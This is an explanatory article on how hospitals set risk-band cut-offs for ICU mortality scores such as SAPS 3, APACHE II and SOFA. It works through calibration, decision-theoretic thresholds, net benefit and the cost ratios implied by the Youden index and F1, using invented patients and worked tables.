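# Choosing risk-category cut-offs for ICU mortality scores

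## From a mortality score to a risk band

An intensive care unit (ICU) mortality score is a number that summarises how likely a critically ill patient is to die. Staff or software calculate it from routine measurements, such as blood pressure, kidney function and level of consciousness, and most scores also count age, chronic illness and the reason for admission. An equation then converts the score into a predicted risk, which is the probability that the patient will die within a stated period, usually before leaving hospital. Hospitals and researchers often divide the range of scores or predicted risks into risk bands with names such as "low", "moderate", "high" and "critical". A cut-off is the value that separates one band from the next. Crossing it may only change a colour on a screen, or it may determine whether a patient gets a visit from a senior doctor, a bed or a drug.

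### The scores

APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) and SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score) are old families of scores that still dominate the prediction of death in the ICU. APACHE II, from 1985, was the most widely used severity score in the world when Vincent and Moreno reviewed such scores in *Clinical review* (2010). It adds up points for age, chronic illness and the worst value of each of twelve physiological measurements in the first 24 hours, to a maximum of 71. The equation that converts this score into a predicted risk also includes the diagnosis, so two patients with the same score can have different predicted risks.

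Moreno, Metnitz and colleagues (2005) built the newest SAPS, *SAPS 3*, on 16,784 admissions to 303 ICUs around the world in late 2002. The score uses only data from within an hour of admission. With a 24-hour window, if a stable patient deteriorates on the first day because of poor care, the worst recorded values become more abnormal and the predicted risk rises, so a death that better care might have prevented looks like an expected one.

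SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) was designed to describe the complications of critical illness as they develop, rather than to predict outcome. It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system), for a total of 0 to 24, and staff can recalculate it every day. According to *The SOFA score*, by Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, the designers, who met in 1994, accepted that any such measure would correlate with mortality. The recent update kept the original purpose. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew on 3.34 million ICU stays in nine countries, but where the data conflicted with the expert panel's view of organ failure, the study protocol gave that view priority over predictive accuracy. Researchers still use SOFA-2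 for prediction. For example, *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues, 2026) tested daily values against death within 30 days in four Swedish ICUs.

Machine-learning models can run on the stream of data in the electronic record and update far more often. *APRICOT-Mamba* (Contreras, Silva and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, a neural network called APRICOT-M. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and assessment scores from the past four hours, plus facts known at admission such as age and chronic conditions. From these it estimates the probabilities that, in the next four hours, the patient will die, leave the unit, be stable, or be unstable. "Unstable" means receiving at least one of four treatments, including a ventilator and drugs that raise blood pressure, so the model partly predicts doctors'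 treatment decisions.

A cut-off of 40% means something quite different for a score taken once at admission than for a model that updates every four hours. A patient has one chance to land in the "high" band with the admission score, but 42 chances in a week with the updating model. The event predicted in each of the updating model's windows is also much rarer than death over a whole hospital stay.

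### One patient

Take an invented patient, a woman of 72 who comes to the emergency room with pneumonia. Her blood pressure stays low despite fluids, a state called septic shock, and she goes to the ICU breathing oxygen through a mask. The official SAPS 3 score sheet gives her these points:

| Item | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to the ICU | same for everyone | 16 |
| Age | 72 | 13 |
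| Location before the ICU | emergency room | 5 |
| Type of admission | unplanned | 3 |
| Reason for admission | septic shock | 5 |
| Surgery | none | 5 |
| Infection | pneumonia | 5 |
| Heart rate | 125 per minute | 5 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 85 mm Hg | 3 |
| Creatinine (a kidney measure) | 1.6 mg/dL | 2 |
| White blood cells | 18 G/L | 2 |
| All other items | in the zero-point range | 0 |
| **Total** | | **64** |

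The points come from logistic regression, the standard method for predicting an outcome that either happens or does not. It works with the odds of death, which are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. Keegan and Soares (2016), in *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality*, give the general form:

ln(odds of death) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

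Each X is a fact about the patient, such as an age group or the presence of cirrhosis. Each β is a weight estimated from past patients whose outcome is known. The equation uses a logarithm because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Moreno and colleagues rounded the weights to whole points so that a doctor could add up the score by hand. The points therefore have no meaning outside their own score. Her heart rate of 125 earns 5 points in SAPS 3 but would earn only 2 in APACHE II, according to the point table reproduced in *Prevalence of deep vein thrombosis*, a study of ICU patients.

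A further regression links the total to death in hospital:

ln(odds of death) = −32.6659 + 7.3068 × ln(score + 20.5958)

Taking the logarithm of the score keeps extreme totals from having too much influence. For a score of 64, the log-odds of death are about −0.24. The odds are therefore e to the power −0.24, or 0.79, and the predicted risk is 0.79 / 1.79, or 44%.

If her hospital labels risks below 10% "low", from 10% to just under 40% "moderate", from 40% to just under 70% "high" and from 70% "critical", she is "high". But Moreno and colleagues also published separate equations for different parts of the world, because the global one fitted some regions badly. In Central and South America, 30% more patients died than it predicted. With the North American equation, her 64 points give a risk of 37%, which lowers her label to "moderate". With the Central and South American equation, they give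 58%, which is still "high". Her risk differs between these equations because each is based on patients from a different region.

SOFA gives yet another number. Suppose her blood oxygen is 70 mm Hg on 40% oxygen and her mean blood pressure is 62. She scores 2 points for the lungs, 1 for the circulation and 1 for the kidneys, for a total of 4. If the nurses then start a low dose of norepinephrine to raise her blood pressure, her circulation score rises from 1 to 3 and her total to 6, although she is no sicker than before. Vincent and Moreno concede that a score which depends on treatment is "not ideal". MDCalc, a clinical calculator website, lists death rates by initial SOFA score. Its rate for 4 or 5 points is 20.2%, far below 44%, partly because SOFA ignores her age. The listed rate jumps from 50.0% at 10 or 11 points to 95.2% at 12 to 14, which looks more like an effect of small patient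 groups than a sudden rise in actual risk.

### A thousand patients and one cut-off

We cannot tell from one patient whether 40% is a sensible place to start the "high" band. This example therefore uses 1,000 hypothetical patients in the same unit, all with a predicted risk from the same model. The last column adds up their predicted risks, which gives the number of deaths to expect if the model is right.

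| Predicted risk | Patients | Died | Survived | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 250 | 140 | 110 | 140 |
| Below 40% | 750 | 60 | 690 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 200 |

The event rate, also called prevalence, is the share of all patients who die, 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the cut-off correctly identifies, 140 of 200, or 70%. Specificity is the share of survivors correctly placed below the cut-off, 690 of 800, or 86%.

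A doctor at the bedside does not yet know who will die, and so needs the predictive values, which are calculated along the rows of the table. The positive predictive value is the share of patients above the cut-off who die, which is 140 of 250, or 56%. The negative predictive value is the share of patients below it who survive, which is 690 of 750, or 92%. So 44% of the patients labelled "high" survive, and 60 of the 200 deaths occur among patients below the cut-off.

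All four figures depend on the cut-off as much as on the model. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a model for ovarian cancer. Raising the cut-off from 6% to 50% lowered the model's sensitivity from 98% to 76% and raised its specificity from 61% to 90%. The paper concludes that "there is no such thing as 'the' sensitivity of a risk model", so a reported sensitivity is incomplete without its cut-off.

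Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should die. The invented model passes a coarse test, since expected and actual deaths match in both rows, but a proper check compares them across the whole range of risks. Real scores are often poorly calibrated. In a German intermediate care unit, a step below intensive care, 30.2% of patients died in hospital. *The predictive performance of SAPS 2 and SAPS 3* gives their mean predicted risk as 29.9% by SAPS 3 and 17.4% by the older SAPS 2. The quarter of patients at highest risk had predicted risks of at least 44% by SAPS 3, but the corresponding threshold by SAPS 2 was only 23%. A "high" band starting at 40% would therefore have included more than a quarter of the unit's patients under SAPS 3 and considerably fewer under SAPS 2.

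Discrimination depends only on how a score ranks patients. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Results at a single cut-off are not enough to calculate the AUROC. The 200 deaths and 800 survivors form 160,000 pairs. In 60% of them, the patient who died is above the cut-off and the survivor is below it, and in 4% the reverse is true. In the other 36%, both patients are on the same side, so the table doesn't show which one had the higher predicted risk. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.60 to 0.96.

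SAPS 3 reached 0.848 in the data used to develop it. Contreras and colleagues report 0.94 to 0.95 for predicting death with APRICOT-M at hospitals not involved in building it. The two results are not directly comparable, because APRICOT-M predicts death in the next four hours, which is probably easier than predicting a death that may be weeks away, as SAPS 3 does. For the change from stable to unstable, where a warning would be more useful, APRICOT-M reached 0.81 to 0.82 at outside hospitals and 0.68 to 0.75 in 215 later patients at one hospital. The researchers collected those 215 patients' data in real time but ran it through the model afterwards.

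A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If no patient in a unit has a predicted risk above 50%, doubling every prediction would leave the AUROC unchanged but push many patients over the 40% line. According to Vincent and Moreno, scores applied to a new population nearly always lose calibration, while their discrimination hardly changes. This is a problem for risk bands because a fixed cut-off on predicted risk depends on calibration.

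The outcome also needs to be specified, as either death in the ICU or death before leaving hospital. *The prognostic accuracy evaluation of SAPS 3, SOFA and APACHE II scores* (Falcão, Barros and colleagues, 2019) reports that, of 3,008 surgical patients in a Brazilian ICU, 5.4% died in the unit and 8.9% died before leaving hospital. Death rates vary even more between units. In one of the ten cohorts behind SOFA-2, 20.5% of patients died in the ICU, compared with 8.1% overall. Predictive values change with the event rate, so the 56% in the table would not hold in a unit with far fewer deaths.

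### From groups to single patients

The first APACHE and SAPS scores estimated the risk of death for groups of ICU patients and, in Vincent and Moreno's words, "were not designed for individual prognostication". SAPS 3 was designed with individual patients as well as whole units in mind, but a predicted risk still describes a group. Keegan and Soares illustrate this with 1,000 patients who each have a predicted mortality of 90%. About 100 of them will survive, as the model predicts.

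Any forecast about one patient, including an experienced doctor's, rests on what happened to others, so this uncertainty is not in itself an objection. But errors that average out across a group do not average out for one person. *Application of a population-based severity scoring system to individual patients* (Booth, Short and colleagues, 2005) reports a test in which 56 trained research staff calculated APACHE II scores for three written cases. Of their total scores, 86% were wrong. For the two less severe cases, the errors fell on both sides of the true score and the average was within three points of it. That is accurate enough for comparing hospitals, but not for a patient whose true score is 24 when a decision depends on reaching 25. Half of the patients in a large registry of severe sepsis had scores between 17 and 28, so a cut-off of 25 falls where scores are common. Most of the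 study's authors worked for Eli Lilly, which sold a sepsis drug whose US label proposed exactly this cut-off, and written cases differ from live charts. Still, with any score, the closer a patient is to the cut-off, the more often a small error changes the risk category.

### What a band is for

How much such a slip matters depends on how the band is used. It matters little when a unit is describing its patients. Managers also compare actual deaths with the deaths the score predicted. *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* (Moralez, Amado and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on this use. The comparison does not strictly need a cut-off, because managers can add up the patients' predicted risks; bands just make the report easier to read.

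A band can also prompt a review, such as when a nurse calls the doctor because a ward patient has moved into the "red" band. A false alarm then takes only a few minutes of staff time, but staff will start to ignore alarms if too many are false. Wynants and colleagues generally prefer a percentage to a category, but they accept risk groups where people must act without time to deliberate.

Allocating a bed or a ventilator is harder, because giving it to one patient may deny it to another. In ordinary times, a low predicted risk can identify patients who would do well in a less intensive unit. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* advises against deciding admission on scores alone and calls them "merely advisory". In a disaster, crisis standards of care, the official plans for rationing life support, may give a score much more weight. The "high" label that normally brings our patient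 a doctor could then lower her priority for a ventilator.

Finally, a cut-off can decide who is eligible for a treatment, as the APACHE II score of 25 did for Lilly's drug. The risk band is then used as a proxy for how much the treatment would lower a patient's chance of dying, but a mortality score estimates only the chance itself. Patients at high risk may have the most to gain, or they may be too ill for the treatment to help.

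The best cut-off could be the one that most clearly separates the patients who died from those who lived, or the one that best balances the harm of missing a patient against the harm of a false alarm. A hospital might settle for a cut-off that produces no more alerts than its staff can answer. The most demanding standard is that patients fare better when clinicians act on this cut-off than when they act on another or on none, which data on past deaths cannot establish.

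## What decision theory says about where to cut

Decision theory sets a cut-off for a particular action, such as sending a senior doctor to the bedside, at the predicted risk where that action begins to do more good than harm. Pauker and Kassirer described this point in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines their "therapeutic threshold" as the probability at which a doctor with no further tests to order is indifferent between treating and not treating. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is closer to what an ICU score is for.

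### One action and four outcomes

A patient above the cut-off is a true positive if the predicted event happens and a false positive if it does not. Below the cut-off, a patient with the event is a false negative and one without it is a true negative. Give each outcome a cost C, in any unit that suits all four. For a patient with predicted risk p, the expected costs are:

acting: p × C(true positive) + (1 − p) × C(false positive)

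not acting: p × C(false negative) + (1 − p) × C(true negative)

The cut-off t is the risk at which the two are equal. Only two differences matter. The harm of a false positive is C(false positive) − C(true negative), the price of acting on someone who did not need it. The benefit of a true positive is C(false negative) − C(true positive), the gain from acting on someone who did. Setting the two expected costs equal and rearranging gives:

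t = harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + benefit of a true positive)

Wynants and colleagues work this out for ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model whose sensitivity changed so much with its cut-off. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. Removing a benign tumour as if it were cancer causes such harm in about 5% of patients, so a false positive counts as 5. A missed cancer counts as 95. A cancer found in time still counts as 15, because some patients do badly anyway, and a true negative counts as 0, because the model needs only a safe ultrasound scan. The benefit of a true positive is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the cut-off is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

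For a calibrated model, the best cut-off depends only on the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, not on the event rate or the AUROC. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem. A better model makes fewer mistakes at that cut-off, but the best cut-off stays the same.

The formula also works backwards, since any cut-off t implies that one true positive is worth (1 − t) / t false positives. A "high" band that starts at 40% and brings a senior doctor to the bedside therefore implies that finding one patient who would otherwise die is worth 1.5 unnecessary visits. Few doctors would agree to that if asked outright. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking directly how many false positives would be tolerable to find one true positive. An answer of 16 gives a cut-off of 1 / (1 + 16), again 6%. They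 add that the cut-off for severe illness should rarely exceed 50%, because a missed case usually does more harm than a false alarm.

The hard part is deciding how much harm to assign to each kind of error. Reliable figures are rare, and doctors value outcomes differently from patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced risk thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing advanced surgery with the ADNEX model. A surgeon using the 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer properly treated, compared with 1.5 at 40%. More data on the model's accuracy would not have settled the clinicians' disagreement.

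### Four bands, three cut-offs

A hospital with four bands needs three cut-offs, and each marks the risk at which two neighbouring actions are equally good. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer use two cut-offs to separate three actions. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cut-off, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between, where testing is the best action.

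As an example, an invented ICU scheme has four possible actions and counts one death as 1,000 points of harm. Compared with routine care, an extra nurse review prevents 2% of deaths, a senior review prevents 5% and an urgent intervention prevents 15%. Each action also causes some harm for every patient who gets it, through complications or by taking staff time from others.

| Action | Cost per patient | Benefit if the patient would otherwise die | Best action from a risk of |
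|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Extra review | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Senior review | 4 | 50 | 10% |
| Urgent intervention | 34 | 150 | 30% |

Each cut-off is the extra harm of the more intensive action divided by its extra benefit. Moving from extra review to senior review adds 3 points of harm for every patient and 30 points of benefit for a patient who would otherwise die, so the two are equally good when the risk of death is 3 / 30, or 10%. Moving from senior review to urgent intervention adds another 30 points of harm and 100 of benefit, so the cut-off is 30%. The earlier formula gives the same answer, because an unneeded step up to urgent intervention does 30 points of harm, a needed one brings a net benefit of 70, and 30 / (30 + 70) is 30%.

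At a risk of 20%, the expected gain over routine care is 3 points for extra review (0.2 × 20 − 1), 6 for senior review and −4 for urgent intervention. Senior review is best, as the table shows.

Suppose the hospital splits the senior-review band at 20% and colours the lower part amber and the upper part orange, but sends the same doctor equally fast to both. The extra cost and extra benefit of orange over amber are both zero, so the formula gives 0 / 0 and any other cut-off would do as well as 20%. Decision theory gives no basis for choosing the edges of a band that has no distinct action, although the band may still be useful for describing the unit's patients.

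An action can also end up with no band. If senior review prevented only 3% of deaths, it would be better than extra review only above a 30% risk of death, but urgent intervention would be better than senior review above 25%. Senior review would then not be the best option for any patient, and the scheme would need three bands. So a hospital cannot decide on four colours before working out the cut-offs.

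The band edges are sensitive to how well the actions work. If urgent intervention prevented 10% of deaths instead of 15%, its cut-off would double to 60%, even if the model and the patients stayed the same. Hospitals seldom know such effects to within a few percentage points, which is one reason to distrust band edges presented as exact.

Published risk bands often come without this arithmetic. For example, many guidelines and authors call a five-year risk of another blood clot high if it exceeds 30%, intermediate at 15% and low at 3% or less. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) observe in *The threshold model revisited* that nobody has explained how these values were chosen, although they affect whether a patient stays on a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

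### What the common statistical rules imply

Many researchers choose the cut-off that gives the best value of some statistical measure in their data, without accounting for the harm done by each kind of error. Wynants and colleagues object that a different sample from the same population could give a different "optimal" cut-off, especially if the sample is small. More fundamentally, each of these measures implies a relative weight for false alarms and missed deaths, which the researcher may never have considered.

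Accuracy is the share of patients whom the cut-off classifies correctly. For a patient whose risk of death is p, the label "high" is wrong with probability 1 − p (the patient survives) and the label "low" is wrong with probability p (the patient dies). "High" is therefore less likely to be wrong when p is above 50%, so a cut-off of 50% maximises accuracy. Choosing the cut-off this way counts a false alarm and a missed death as equally bad.

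That is a strange value to place on a death, and accuracy is also not very informative when deaths are uncommon. Among the 1,000 hypothetical patients with 200 deaths, the cut-off of 40% classified 83% correctly, but calling nobody "high" would classify 80% correctly. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. At the third, a health conference, the AUROC was the most common.

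The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. With 200 deaths and 800 survivors, each death that moves above the cut-off adds 1/200 to sensitivity, and each survivor who moves above it takes 1/800 from specificity, so one missed death counts as much as four false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to include a patient with risk p raises the expected index if p/200 is greater than (1 − p)/800. This holds when the odds p / (1 − p) exceed 200/800, or when p exceeds 20%. The index is therefore highest when the cut-off equals the event rate.

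The number of false alarms that the Youden index equates with one missed death depends on the event rate, not on anyone's view of how bad a missed death is. In the Brazilian surgical ICU that Falcão and colleagues studied, one missed death would count as much as about 18 false alarms if the score predicts death in the unit (5.4% of patients), but only about 10 if it predicts death before leaving hospital (8.9%).

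*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) gives the general proof. Smits shows that the index weights false positives and false negatives equally only at an event rate of 50%, although Youden had written that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". At 25%, one missed case counts as three false alarms, and at 75% the ratio reverses. The index would therefore treat a missed lung tumour as less serious in men than in women, because lung tumours are more common in men, and Smits doubts that any cancer specialist would agree.

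The index still has some merit. Smits points out that when a disease is rare, a positive screening test often leads only to a doctor's appointment, so many false alarms are tolerable. When it is common, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, so a stricter cut-off makes sense. The index suits both cases only by coincidence, and in an ICU a high event rate can just as well mean that there are more patients to rescue. Smits objects to using the index by default.

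The F1 score is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, which equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of patients above the cut-off and the number of deaths. Moving one more patient with risk p above the cut-off adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. The score rises if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best cut-off is half the best F1 score. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for calibrated models, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gives a short derivation by calculus.

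For the 1,000 patients, the cut-off of 40% gives an F1 of 2 × 140 / (250 + 200), or 0.62. Half of that is 31%, so including patients with a risk of 35% would raise the score, and the best cut-off is between 31% and 40%. At a cut-off of 31%, one missed death counts as much as 2.2 false alarms.

The cut-off that maximises F1 is half the model's best F1, and F1 can never exceed 1, so the cut-off can never exceed 50%. A weaker model with a best F1 of 0.3 would have a cut-off of 15%, which treats missed deaths as more serious only because the predictions are worse. Lipton and colleagues prove that with a useless model, which gives everyone the same risk, the rule puts every patient above the cut-off. The cut-off also depends on the other patients in the data. In one of their examples, a case with a probability of 10% is above the cut-off when it is the highest in its batch, but it would need more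 than 33% in a large batch where all the others have 50%.

Van Calster and colleagues instead place the natural cut-off for F1 at the event rate. This conflicts with Lipton's proof that the cut-off is half the F1 score, and the proof is correct. The two values match only by chance. They were close in the simulation that Van Calster and colleagues used, where the event rate was 30% and half the F1 score was about 28%.

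The ADNEX data of Wynants and colleagues show how much the choice of rule matters. The cut-off based on the relative harms of the two types of error was 6% and missed 2% of the cancers. The cut-off with the fewest errors was 31% and missed 12%, while a cut-off at the event rate, 41%, missed 17%. In theory, the cut-off with the fewest errors should have been 50%. Chance or imperfect calibration could explain the difference, since the derivations above hold only if half of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% have the event.

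### Net benefit

Once someone has chosen a cut-off for a stated reason, net benefit measures how well a model does there. It is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, per patient:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients, and t / (1 − t) is the weight that the cut-off gives a false positive relative to a true positive. Van Calster and colleagues calculate net benefit for 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of them malignant. At a cut-off of 10%, ADNEX put 414 women with cancer and 164 without it in the high-risk group. Nine false positives cancel out one true positive, so the net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.443.

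The model's net benefit means little until it is compared with that of not using the model. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would find every cancer but add 460 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.428. Advanced surgery for none has a net benefit of zero. Using the model is therefore equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no increase in unnecessary operations. Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of cut-offs, a method called decision curve analysis, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares with a similar graph of costs. ADNEX did better than both alternatives at every cut-off from 5% to 40%.

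A badly chosen cut-off can make a good model worse than no model. Suppose the action for the 1,000 ICU patients is a quick review, and the staff would accept 19 false alarms to find one patient who would otherwise die. With a cut-off of 40%, the unit finds 140 such patients and has 110 false alarms, which offset about 6 of the patients found, for a net benefit of 134. Reviewing everyone finds all 200 and has 800 false alarms, which offset about 42, for a net benefit of 158. The unit would do better to review every patient without the score, or to lower the cut-off to 5%.

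This also shows what is wrong with judging a model by accuracy, the Youden index or F1 at a cut-off chosen for clinical reasons. Van Calster and colleagues call a measure "proper" if correct predictions score, on average, at least as well as any others. They found that all the classification measures they examined, including sensitivity and specificity on their own, are improper at clinically relevant cut-offs other than 50% or the event rate. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reports the same finding.

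Their simulation shows how this happens. They generated 2,000 sets of 1,000 people with known true risks and set the cut-off at 10%. The true risks classified 41% of people correctly. A distorted model divided every risk below 50% by ten, which put all those people under the cut-off. This raised the effective cut-off to 50%, the value that maximises accuracy, and the model classified 74% correctly. But net benefit was higher for the true risks (0.231) than for the distorted ones (0.096).

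The same thing happened with real patients when Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, which had predicted too few cancers among the 894 women. At the 10% cut-off, net benefit hardly changed, from 0.443 to 0.444. But accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.76, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the recalibration.

Net benefit counts the patients whom the model correctly places above the cut-off, on the assumption that acting on them helps. Despite its name, it can therefore be high in a unit where senior review of these patients prevents no deaths.

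### When there are not enough places

In the decisions discussed so far, reviewing one patient did not prevent the review of another. Flores and colleagues use ICU beds as their example of decisions linked by a fixed quota. A hospital with K beds can admit the K patients with the highest predicted risk, and the cut-off is the risk of the last patient admitted. Calibration is vital for a cut-off based on the consequences of each decision, but here it doesn't affect who gets a bed, because only the ranking matters.

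Staff time works in much the same way. Suppose the senior doctor in the invented ICU can do ten reviews in a shift. On a quiet day, six patients fall in the senior-review band, and the doctor sees all six. On a busy day there are sixteen, and the doctor sees the ten at highest risk. If the tenth has a risk of 18%, the cut-off that day is 18%, even though senior review is worthwhile from 10%. A patient with a risk of 15% would get a senior review on the quiet day but not on the busy one.

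The original cut-off is still useful when places run short, because it helps measure the loss from the shortage. If the eleventh patient on the busy day has a risk of 17%, giving them an extra review instead of a senior one loses 0.17 × 30 − 3, or 2.1 points. That is the value of one more senior review slot that day, which a manager can compare with the price of another doctor. The cut-off also gives a reason not to fill spare slots automatically on a quiet day, since below 10% a senior review costs more points than it gains. An idle doctor's time does cost less than 4 points, but this should be handled by lowering the cost and recalculating the cut-off.

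Wynants and colleagues account for scarcity in the harm they assign to a false positive. Where waiting lists are long, a false positive does more harm because it delays care for someone who needs it, so the cut-off should rise. In principle this gives the same result as a quota, because some level of harm per place used would make exactly K patients qualify. In practice a hospital knows how many beds it has far better than it knows that level of harm, so a ranking is easier to use. But a ranking always fills the quota, even if the last patient given a place does not need it, and it is only as good as the quantity used to rank patients.

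### Risk of death and capacity to benefit

Pauker and Kassirer's formula was for uncertain diagnoses, where the doctor does not know whether the patient has the disease but knows roughly what treatment would do for someone who has it. A mortality score instead predicts the event that treatment is meant to prevent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues show that careless use of the formula with such a score counts the risk twice.

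Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of deaths, and its side effects are as bad as 2 deaths per 100 patients treated. In a trial where 40% of untreated patients died, it would prevent 10 deaths per 100. A doctor who divides the harm by this benefit gets a cut-off of 2/10, or 20%. But the 10 deaths already include the trial's risk of 40%, and comparing the result with the patient's own risk brings risk in a second time. The correct calculation divides the harm by the relative risk reduction, the share of deaths that the treatment prevents:

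t = harm of treatment / relative risk reduction

This gives 2/25, or 8%. The mistake always makes the cut-off too high, so some patients who would have benefited go untreated. The ICU scheme above avoids this mistake because the benefits in the table are for a patient who would otherwise die.

The corrected formula still assumes that the treatment prevents the same share of deaths at every level of risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for most treatments. If it holds, benefit rises in proportion to risk, so the sickest patients have the most to gain. Exceptions are plausible in intensive care, because some patients are dying of something that no treatment can reverse. The next table shows a hypothetical treatment that does harm equivalent to 3 deaths per 100 patients and works less well in the very sick.

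| Risk of death without treatment | Share of deaths prevented | Deaths prevented per 100 patients | Net gain per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 40% | 20% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 15% | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 2% | 1.9 | −1.1 |

Patients at 10% and 95% risk are both better off without the treatment, for opposite reasons. Treating everyone above a single cut-off would harm the sickest group, so the treatment needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. The difference between selecting by risk and selecting by benefit grows when treatment is scarce. If only two of these four groups can be treated, treating the two at highest risk (95% and 70%) would give net gains of −1.1 and 7.5 per 100, while treating the two that benefit most (70% and 40%) would give 7.5 and 5.0.

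The choice of cut-off depends on the second column, which a mortality score does not provide. That column has to come from studies that compare treated with untreated patients at different levels of risk, preferably randomised trials. Without them, a rule that treats high risk as a sign of high benefit, like the APACHE II cut-off for Lilly's sepsis drug drotrecogin alfa, rests on a guess, and so does a rule that denies treatment to the sickest.

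The first column is less certain than it looks, because a score built from past ICU patients predicts death under the care those patients received, which may already have included the treatment in question. Using the score can also change the outcomes it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination and calibration after a hospital adopts it and still make patients worse off. They call the worst cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. If doctors use a model to withhold treatment from patients with a high predicted risk, more of those patients die, and its predictions appear accurate.

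### Whether to use bands at all

Wynants and colleagues object to bands mainly because everyone in a band is treated as if they had the same risk, while two people on either side of a cut-off may get different care despite having almost equal risks. A woman with a 30% risk of cancer might be "low-risk" under some cut-off, yet she and her doctor could well decide differently if they knew the number. Wynants and colleagues think the case for percentages is strongest in counselling and shared decisions, where patients can set their own cut-offs.

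Decision theory supports them there, but for a narrower reason than loss of information. If the harms of treating and of withholding treatment, and the weight people give them, were the same for every patient, a scheme with one band per action would lose nothing relevant to the choice, because the band would determine the best action. But both vary. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than a mildly ill one, and that clinicians and informed patients weigh the risks differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's view in their formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it.

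Suppose the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia has a 44% risk of death without urgent intervention. Under the ICU scheme's standard weights, urgent intervention is best for her because its cut-off is 30%. But if she dreads a ventilator and gives the extra harms of urgent intervention twice the standard weight, her own cut-off is 60% and a senior review is the better choice. She and her doctor could not work this out if they were given only the category "critical".

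A nurse with a dozen patients at night cannot discuss preferences with each of them. For urgent triage, Wynants and colleagues accept risk bands tied to recommended actions. The hospital then weighs the benefits and harms in advance, but it has to assume that every patient has the same preferences. It can still show the percentage next to the colour, so that a doctor with more time can start from the patient's own preferences.

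## What statistical theory says about bands, calibration and event rates

Decision theory sets a cut-off at a true risk of death, but a hospital can apply it only to a predicted risk. If the predictions are wrong, patients with a predicted risk of 30% may have a true risk of 20% or 50%. Grouping patients into bands also discards the differences in risk within each band, and a model built in a unit with many deaths may be inaccurate in a unit with few. Statistical theory gives the size of each error, given the necessary inputs.

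### What a label leaves out

Suppose a "moderate" band runs from 20% to 50%. Patients with predicted risks of 21% and 49% share the label, although the second is more than twice as likely to die. Patients at 19% and 21% get different labels for almost the same risk. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, calls a model with such a jump at the cut-off "biologically unrealistic".

The lost information matters when someone uses the label for a decision it wasn't designed for. For example, the label "moderate" doesn't help a doctor decide whether to give a treatment that is worthwhile above a 30% risk.

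The loss also shows up in the AUROC. Suppose 300 patients fall into three equal groups, with death rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. A score that separates all three groups has an AUROC of 0.77, counting a tie between a patient who dies and a survivor as half. A single cut-off that merges the upper two groups reduces the AUROC to 0.68, and one that merges the lower two reduces it to 0.72.

The position of the cut-off changes the death rate of both bands, although the same 75 patients die:

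| Position of the cut-off | Death rate in the lower band | Death rate in the upper band | Death rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the 5% and 20% groups | 5% | 35% | 25% |
| Between the 20% and 50% groups | 12.5% | 50% | 25% |

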